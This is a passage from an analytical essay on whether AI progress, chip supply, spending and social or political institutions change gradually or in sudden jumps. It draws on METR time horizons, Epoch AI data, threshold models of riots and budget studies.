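| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Task length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
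| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

Someone who tested these systems only on 100-step tasks would see almost no progress as accuracy per step rose from 90 to 95 per cent, then a sudden improvement as it rose further. The last column grows quickly because halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the length of task that a system can complete half the time. The calculation is only a guide, because real systems sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes.

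*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score produces many of these leaps. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same kinds of model improved smoothly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) say in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that such scoring may explain part of the abruptness.

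The critique matters less to someone who needs a completely correct answer. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so the leap is real for the accountant even if the underlying skill grew steadily. The critique is more useful for forecasting, because partial scores can show progress while the rate of complete success is still close to zero.

Partial scores help only if forecasters know which level leads to which ability. In comments on Alexander's essay, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have said in advance which level of perplexity would make a model useful. Alexander illustrates the problem with an AI whose score improves by one point a year, but which is useless one year and able to take over the world the next. Yudkowsky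 compares gradualist arguments based on such scores to a shell game. Christiano replied that he would happily forecast sales, jobs or any benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a measure if he disliked those.

Forecasters can use a smooth trend to predict its next value very well and still be unable to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They can do better when they can break the ability into steps and test each step separately, as in the table, but they can't do this for an ability whose steps nobody knows.

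Some sudden changes in training seem to persist even when performance is scored differently. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't. The probability of learning it rose smoothly with model size, but a series of models with only one run at each size could appear to jump in ability. This matters at the frontier because a developer can rarely afford to train its largest model many times, so whether a given generation has the skill may depend on chance.

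Katja Grace, quoted in the *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments*, considers a sudden change within one training run important only if it makes the finished system much better than its predecessor. That standard is reasonable for judging products, but less so for a team monitoring a model during training, because the abilities the team has to contain may change between two checks.

### Thousands of job tasks

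Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for sudden AI progress in ordinary work. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI goes from failing to succeeding at a narrow group of tasks within a short time, with "rising tides", in which it gradually gets better at almost everything. To tell the two apart, they measured how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a modest improvement in AI takes some tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success, whereas if it falls gently, the same improvement raises the success rate a little on tasks of every length.

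The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10 per cent of the time. This left 6,648 tasks, in occupations from law to machine repair. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and had five of 41 models answer every example. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

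The answers reached that standard 60 per cent of the time. When a task would take a person ten times as long, the success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60 to just over 53 per cent. About half of the 22 job families showed no statistically clear relationship between task length and success. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

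If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in compute may slow. They also conclude that governments have several years to prepare, although AI would be getting better at nearly all the text-based tasks workers do.

METR's data on research and software tasks give a much steeper curve. Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to those data and found a slope of −1.08, compared with −0.27 in their own survey. At −1.08, making a task ten times longer cuts success from 60 per cent to about 34, and success falls from 80 to 20 per cent as tasks become about 370 times longer. At −0.27, the same fall would require tasks to become about 20 billion times longer, which is far outside the range of any job.

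The researchers checked several explanations for the difference. Some of METR's tasks take a person just seconds, but leaving out the shortest changed the slope only to −0.99. Errors in the reported task times could also flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR mostly uses problems with a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the job tasks have several acceptable answers.

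Subject matter alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the survey was still only −0.29. The way the researchers selected and scored the tasks probably contributes. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or consulting anyone. A report that takes a person three days may include two days of finding documents and talking to colleagues, and the prompt removes that work. Raters also judged only the final text and might accept an answer with a small flaw, whereas a program with a small flaw may fail its test completely. The survey is therefore good evidence about written answers to self-contained questions, but weaker evidence about AI agents carrying out long projects.

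Much of AI research consists of long chains of programming and experiments, which resemble METR's tasks more closely than the survey's. Progress could therefore seem gradual in most offices but sudden inside AI companies.

### What time horizons measure

The slope also affects the meaning of METR's time horizons, which are usually quoted at a success rate of 50 per cent. In the job survey, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Because the survey's curve is so flat, this corresponds to a gain of only 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks of a fixed length. A year of doublings at that rate would raise success from 50 to about 59 per cent, compared with about 81 per cent if the curve had the slope of METR's data. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates because, on a nearly flat curve, a small improvement in success produces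 a very large increase in the horizon.

METR's own time horizons have grown quickly without an obvious jump. They rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months. The series seems to contain a trend break, though its exact size is uncertain.

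As in other fast trends, a ten-year jump would have to be enormous, multiplying the time horizon by about 400,000 at the older pace. But even a single model only a year or two ahead of trend could overtake most safety preparations. METR might also fail to detect such a jump, because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and so can't yet tell a model slightly beyond that limit from one far beyond it.

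### Smooth indexes and sudden test results

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a much wider range of tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year, and the gain between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. Growth therefore clearly sped up around April 2024 and then stayed fairly steady for more than two years.

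No single model on that path comes close to a ten-year jump. Before the break, the index rose by about 8 points a year. It has gained 41 points since GPT-4, which would have taken about five years at that pace and took three and a half, so these models together have put the index less than two years ahead of its old trend.

Combining many tests makes an index smoother than its parts. Suppose an index is the average of 50 tests, and each month models go from 0 to 100 per cent on a different one. Every test shows a leap, but the index rises by a steady 2 points a month. Epoch AI uses a statistical model instead of a plain average, but successive leaps on different tests can still produce a steady line. The ECI is therefore good evidence that general capability has risen smoothly, as Christiano expected and as Google DeepMind's plan requires, but much weaker evidence about any one ability.

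Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must navigate unfamiliar interactive environments, rose far more abruptly. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Test designers look for problems that current models can't solve, so scores on a new test usually start near zero and have plenty of room to rise. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend, so nobody can say how many years of progress at the previous rate its rise equals.

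Even here, the shape of the rise depends on the scale. The gain from March to July was slightly smaller than the gain from July to September in percentage points, but far larger in the odds of success, which rose about 86-fold by July and then less than fourfold by September.

On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same test with a different *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The 62.7 per cent came from the standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare developers' models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the best score had gained between July and September. Anyone who tested the model only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what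 it could do. A developer could improve the software around a model already in use and produce a similar leap without further training.

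## Compute and spending

The total stock of AI chips has grown quickly but smoothly because nobody can double the world's supply overnight, though a developer can change the software around a model that fast. The compute used in a single training run has varied more and has sometimes fallen from one model to the next. Within months, a company can multiply the share of its chips that it uses for one purpose.

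### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. To add up chips of different designs, it counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier.

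The stock of computing power is hard to increase suddenly because it comes from several years of chip production. Chip factories, power supplies and data centres also take years to plan and build, so extra money buys few extra chips at first. If every factory doubled its output for three months, the stock would grow by about 70 per cent in that quarter instead of 35, putting it little more than two months ahead of trend. Getting ten years ahead would require multiplying the stock by about 150,000.

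Sales can change more abruptly than the stock. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales continue at that pace, growth in the stock will also settle at 2.5-fold a year, so the figure of 3.3 may be too high for the next few years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

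One supplier's shipments can jump without much changing the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The extra million H100-equivalents was less than 5 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power.

### Training runs that shrink and rebound

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is faster than the world's stock of chips has grown in recent years, so the largest runs have probably taken a rising share of it. Individual models can differ greatly from this trend. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

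Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, as on the post-training that follows. In 2024 researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. OpenAI might have gained even more by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but with competitors close behind, it didn't have time to run the extra experiments and gather the extra data this would have required.

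The savings left room for larger training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have allowed about 56 times as much. The supply of chips kept growing during that time. Epoch AI therefore expected training runs to grow quickly again once post-training took up a large part of the budget.

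### Moving chips from one use to another

The most abrupt changes happen when a company finds a new use for chips it already has. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, whereas the world's stock of compute would need almost four years to grow that much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports smaller growth by another measure, with the number of tokens (short pieces of text) processed by OpenAI's internal agents rising only about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that neither number measures research progress on its own. Growth in a share is also limited, since one that has risen from 0.5 to 50 per cent can at most double again.

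Restrictions can move compute just as fast. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI began to require more secure environments for work on GPT-6 Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training and experiments covered by OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute. These figures imply that the Astra-class share dropped from about 25 to 11 per cent, while total use fell by only about 2 per cent. Limiting one use of chips may therefore do little to limit total use.

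Companies can also take over chips from one another. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five AI developers with the most compute had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of what was operating worldwide. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and required no new chips.

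This kind of growth has a limit. If the two largest buyers had 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their supply every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. From then on, their supply could grow hardly any faster than total production.

### Software that improves every chip at once

A company can put a better algorithm on all its machines within days, whereas it has to buy and install new chips one by one. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that rewriting the low-level code that runs its models, partly with GPT-5.6's help, cut the cost of serving them by 20 per cent. The same chips can then do 25 per cent more work, which matches the growth in the computing capacity of the world's chips over a little more than two months. GPT-5.6 also improved the small model that drafts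 text for the large one to check, which made generating text more than 15 per cent more efficient.

A method that cuts the compute needed for a task to a tenth has the same effect on that task as two years of growth in the chip stock. If everyone with a share of the 20 million H100-equivalents adopted the method, it would be like adding another 180 million for that task. But the company that finds the method may keep it secret, and it may not help with other tasks.

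According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Software may not account for all of the remaining factor of about 1.8, because chips can also improve in ways that their peak speed doesn't capture, such as faster memory.

### What a cap on training runs would store up

An overhang forms when capacity grows but something prevents developers from using it. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years while the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. On the day the cap ends, a developer using the same share of the stock as before the cap can start a run about 11 times as large (3.3 × 3.3).

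The developer could also devote a larger share of its research compute to its largest run. Epoch AI found that final training runs take up only a small part of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that raised this share from a tenth to half could make the run about 54 times larger.

The elevenfold run isn't a jump by AI Impacts' definition, because it is below the old trend. Without the cap, runs would have grown fivefold a year, making them 25 times larger after those two years. The elevenfold increase is still a large step for the people who have to test the resulting model. By the relationship between training compute and the ECI that Cunningham and colleagues use, it adds about 16 points, so a single model would bring roughly a year of progress at the recent rate.

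One objection is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for their largest runs. The next table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of 2025, about 13 million of them sold that year. It ignores chips that wear out.

| Chip sales during a two-year cap | Stock at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| High enough for 3.3-fold growth in the stock each year | 11 times |
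| Same as in 2025 | 2.3 times |
| Half as high as in 2025 | 1.7 times |
| None | no change |

Weaker demand could therefore remove most of the overhang, but some would remain as long as factories kept selling chips. A cap on training alone probably wouldn't make demand collapse, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its existing models, and customers would still want to use them.

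Developers would also lose experience with large runs. After two years, a team would have to train a model eleven times larger than any it had tried, and equipment and methods that worked at the smaller size might fail. OpenAI had difficulty applying its new post-training methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, which suggests the problem is real. Preparing and training the more capable model would take months, so it would appear well after the cap ended. However, developers could keep testing new methods in small runs during the cap. If some of those methods work much better at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, the first large run would benefit from all of them at once.

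### Spending in 2026

Surges in spending helped produce some historical jumps, most clearly in the Manhattan Project. A surge would be much less likely to produce a jump in AI, because so much money is already going into it. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A government programme that spent another $100 billion a year would raise the total by only a tenth. The government could change who controls compute much faster by taking over chips that companies already own.

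Spending also can't keep rising at the rate the leading companies are used to. Once they use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Six doublings would take spending from 1 to 64 per cent of today's world output. Compute growth will have to slow long before that unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

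### How supply could fall

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a war or an earthquake stopped production there, the stock of chips would stop growing, which would be a severe break in the trend, but it would not shrink, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A much smaller failure could also hold up production, because every stage is essential. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves.

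Export controls can cut one country's supply of chips while the world's supply continues to grow. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to the A800 and H800, two chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers under earlier rules. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the two fell from about 66,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of that year to 23,000 in the fourth, while sales of Nvidia's main H100 line rose from 260,000 to 422,000. Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI found trade records from 2024 and 2025 consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

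The loss of one large data centre would matter much more to its tenant than to the world. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana housed about 500,000 of Anthropic's roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but only about 3 per cent of the world's operating compute. Cancelling a site before it opens removes no existing chips, and the chips meant for it can go to another site that has enough electricity. Electricity may become harder to find. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts more than ten in 2027. Shortages would probably delay one site after another, slowing growth gradually.

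Financing could reverse faster than any of these physical inputs, because lenders and investors can change their minds within weeks. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, the group would need savings, loans or new investors to keep building. Developers' bills are also growing, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

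A financial crash could halve orders for chips within a year. But even if sales fell to half their 2025 level, the stock of chips would still grow by about two thirds over two years, as the table shows. Failed companies would also have to sell or rent out their chips. A developer that still had money might then find compute cheaper and easier to get than during the boom.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

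Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute did. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. Between 2019 and 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at fairly constant rates. Together these assumptions imply that

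growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

where *c* is a constant and research compute includes both training and experiments. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that each come in several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was nearly linear on logarithmic scales but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

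They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model projects that an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off among large models is real, the delays are longer, and a system that completes week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

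These forecasts assume that compute, not research labour, limits better algorithms, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference: halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Automated researchers could make much more difference if they could replace scarce experiments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will automate much of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

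OpenAI's time horizons and research compute rose at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, but recent progress doesn't fit the proportional rule well. If time horizons now double about every four months, they grow eightfold a year. OpenAI's total compute only quadrupled in 2025, and the share that went to research fell. Something besides compute, most likely the new post-training methods, has therefore contributed a great deal, so the projected dates may be too late. But Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing at its recent pace for much more than a year. The growth of time horizons could then slow towards that of compute, shortly before compute growth also slows.

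## Laws, states and social norms

A change in export rules can cut a country's supply of AI chips within months. But many laws and norms stay the same for years while conditions around them change, and then change all at once. Sociologists explain this by pointing out that people watch one another before they act. Political scientists point to governments' limited attention and to the number of people who can block a law.

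### Thresholds in a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of the group who must join before that person does.

Suppose each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a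 lone troublemaker.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of *x* or less, and r(t) is the share rioting at step *t*, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(*r*) equals *r*, where *r* is the share of people rioting and F(*r*) is the share whose thresholds have been met. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins when it is 13, with the jump at about 12.2. The thresholds in a crowd can therefore become gradually more varied with little visible effect, until one more small change produces a full riot.

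Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds, from 0 to 99, are equally common in a city. If crowds of 100 gather at random, 37 per cent of them will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 per cent will contain one person willing to start but nobody who would join after just one other. About half of the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, so two cities with the same mix of attitudes can have very different histories of rioting.

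The full riot in the first example is also fragile. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which friends influence people more than strangers do, usually only one person rioted, and rarely more than five or ten did. If real norms resemble these examples, most attempts to change them will fail, even when a slightly different start would have produced a large change.

### Revolutions that nobody expected

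Thresholds are even harder to observe when people hide their opinions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls this *preference falsification*. In the model, people choosing a side in public weigh the rewards and punishments they expect against the discomfort of misrepresenting their views. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer, so people with milder objections join and make it look larger still. A government that most people privately dislike can therefore seem secure until a minor event starts this process.

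Kuran cites people who failed to foresee revolutions despite having good information and much to lose. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people of his age would die before the revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired the following April.

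Revolutions are harder to forecast than most of the technological jumps. Anyone could have followed the speed of rockets before a missile crossed the Atlantic, but people have reason to conceal their private opinions. Kuran thinks a revolution looks inevitable afterward because people then speak freely. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he added the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election to the list of surprises. The two votes fit his explanation less well, since a secret ballot lets people act on a hidden preference without waiting for others.

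Hidden preferences can explain almost any surprise after the fact, which makes Kuran's theory hard to test. He chose revolutions that had surprised people, so his cases can't be used to estimate how often unpopular governments fall. He accepts that some fundamental conflicts become visible gradually, and that long civil wars can change a regime without a sudden collapse.

### A tipping point in the laboratory

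Testing for a tipping point requires varying the size of a minority while everything else stays the same. Centola, Becker and colleagues did this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two players earned money if they typed the same name for the face and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name.

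The researchers then added people who were told to use the same new name in every round. This committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of the total in five groups and between 25 and 31 per cent in the other five. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the last round an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name. The five larger minorities each won over most of the ordinary players, and those of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of them. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

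A simple model explains the result. If players choose the name that would have earned them the most in their last dozen or so encounters, a minority that never switches names gradually takes up more of the others' memories. This rule correctly predicted 80 per cent of the players' choices, and it predicts a tipping point of 24.3 per cent for large populations. Longer memories raise the figure, but it stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 encounters.

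Centola and colleagues don't expect the tipping point to be 25 per cent in every case. Earlier theories and case studies had suggested anything from 10 to 40 per cent. The players in their experiment had no attachment to the name of a face, and nobody was committed to defending the old name. In disputes over abortion or religion, both sides have members who will not change their minds, so a quarter of the population pushing for change may not achieve any. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist where people mainly want to match one another, as they do with language, manners and technical standards.

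### Why governments move in bursts

A government has fewer people to coordinate than a society does, but its formal rules make coordination harder. As a result, long periods of small adjustments end in short bursts of major change. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from the study of fossils.

American pensions are an example. In 1940 Social Security covered only 6 per cent of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged Congress to expand it, and members introduced 54 bills to do so in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have raised money for the war, because workers would have paid in for years before they collected anything. But Congress made only two minor changes in ten years. Then in August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 per cent and covered many more people. Inflation-adjusted spending,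 which had grown by 3 per cent in the previous year, grew by 71 per cent over the next two. If 3 per cent was the normal pace, this put spending about 16 years ahead of trend.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, explain such delays by the costs of reaching a decision. Some of these costs come from *veto points*, places where somebody can stop a proposal. An American bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. Limited attention is another cost. Officials follow a few indicators and ignore most of what happens, so they may not notice for years that a policy has stopped working. When they do notice, they have a large accumulated error to correct. In simplified form,

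response = benefit of acting − cost of acting

and nothing happens while the cost is larger. The researchers compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates of the Earth's crust together until the pressure overcomes it.

### Testing the pattern with budgets

If governments responded smoothly to many independent pieces of information, yearly changes in policy should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction in that response should produce more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones. The table compares a normal distribution with a double exponential distribution that has the same standard deviation but a sharper peak and heavier tails.

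| Size of change, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 38% | 51% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 27% | 18% |
| More than 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,200 |

Jones and his co-authors calculated the annual, inflation-adjusted percentage change in each category of the American federal budget from 1947 to 2000 and pooled the results. They did the same for laws, congressional hearings, elections, newspaper coverage and share prices. They measured *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

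| Kind of change | Lowest kurtosis | Highest kurtosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, share prices and general news coverage | 3.7 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Executive orders, laws, hearings and specialist coverage of Congress | 9.8 | 29.3 | 22.8 |
| Budgets | 59.6 | 85.3 | 72.4 |

The order mostly fits the theory, since changing a budget requires broad agreement, while buying a share needs nobody's. But laws had a lower kurtosis than hearings, even though passing a law is much harder than arranging a hearing. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) later found that, in each country they studied, kurtosis was higher for institutions where decisions were harder to reach.

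Kurtosis is a crude measure because a handful of extreme years can dominate it. Pooling budget categories that differ in volatility can also raise it. Suppose half of all categories vary by about 2 per cent a year and the other half by about 20 per cent, each following its own bell curve. Together they have a kurtosis of almost 6, although no category has ever had a burst. Pooling could produce a kurtosis of 85 only if no more than about one category in 30 were volatile and those categories varied far more than the rest. Differences between categories may explain part of the result, but cases like Social Security suggest they don't explain all of it.

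The shape of the tails is also uncertain. In 2003 Bryan Jones and his co-authors concluded that budget changes follow a *power law*, in which extreme changes are even more common than in a double exponential. They relied on graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. Jones later warned, with Fatke and Breunig in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020), that such graphs can mislead, since other distributions can look nearly straight over a limited range. The warning matters when estimating the chance of a very large change, but it doesn't undermine the finding that budget changes depart from a normal distribution.

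### Slow changes that add up

A different group of political scientists argues that the search for bursts misses much of how institutions change. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), describe transformations that take decades and have no decisive moment. They distinguish four main processes:

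- *Displacement*: new rules replace old ones, sometimes over a long period.
- *Layering*: legislators add new rules alongside the old ones, such as private pensions next to a public scheme, and the addition gradually becomes more important.
- *Drift*: the rules stay the same while the world changes around them.
- *Conversion*: people use existing rules for a new purpose.

The American federal minimum wage illustrates drift. Congress left it at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while rising prices reduced its purchasing power by about a third. A count of changes in the law over those years would be zero. German apprenticeships are Thelen's best-known case of conversion. An 1897 law gave craft associations control over training, partly to build up a conservative counterweight to the labour movement. Over the following century, this became a system in which trade unions helped run training for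 industry.

Both these accounts and punctuated equilibrium can be true, because their researchers measure different things. Budget researchers count yearly changes in what governments decide, while Streeck, Thelen and Mahoney look at what an institution does for people over several decades. In the American budget data, most of the total change came from the extreme years. No comparable figure exists for slow transformation, because its supporters have mostly studied individual cases that they chose for the purpose. Drift can also lead to a sudden change, as when a benefit loses value for so long that voters demand a large correction.

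The Seshat database records features of past societies, such as population, levels of administration, writing and money, usually century by century. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) used it to compare 414 societies from the past 10,000 years and found that these features tend to rise together. A single scale of complexity accounted for about three quarters of the variation. In *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer (2024) lined up the records of 23 regions, fitted one S-shaped curve to them, and found that the main rise in complexity took roughly 2,500 years.

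Change that is slow on average can still include abrupt steps. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020), also using Seshat, found that societies first grew in population and territory up to a certain scale, then mainly developed better ways to handle information, such as writing and money, before growing larger again. The thresholds between these stages describe the order of development but give little indication of its speed in any one place. Records kept by the century can't show whether a reform took five years or eighty. Where historians lack evidence, the same recorded value may also cover several centuries and make a society look more static than it was. Seshat is therefore strong evidence against states appearing everywhere at once, but weak evidence about how suddenly any particular state arose.

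### Wars and collapses

Institutions can also collapse suddenly. In 1991 the Soviet Union, after almost 70 years, broke up into fifteen countries within a few months of a failed coup. Granovetter's model also allows for collapse, through what he calls a reverse bandwagon, in which a few people leave and cause others to follow. Soldiers face much the same choice when they see their comrades desert. Many groups often have to agree before an institution can be built, but it can end if just one of them, such as the army, defects.

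A war can cause a country's economy to collapse along with its government. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's output halved between 1944 and 1945, to about its level in the early 1920s. Output had passed its wartime peak by 1953, partly because people still had the skills and knowledge they had gained before the war.

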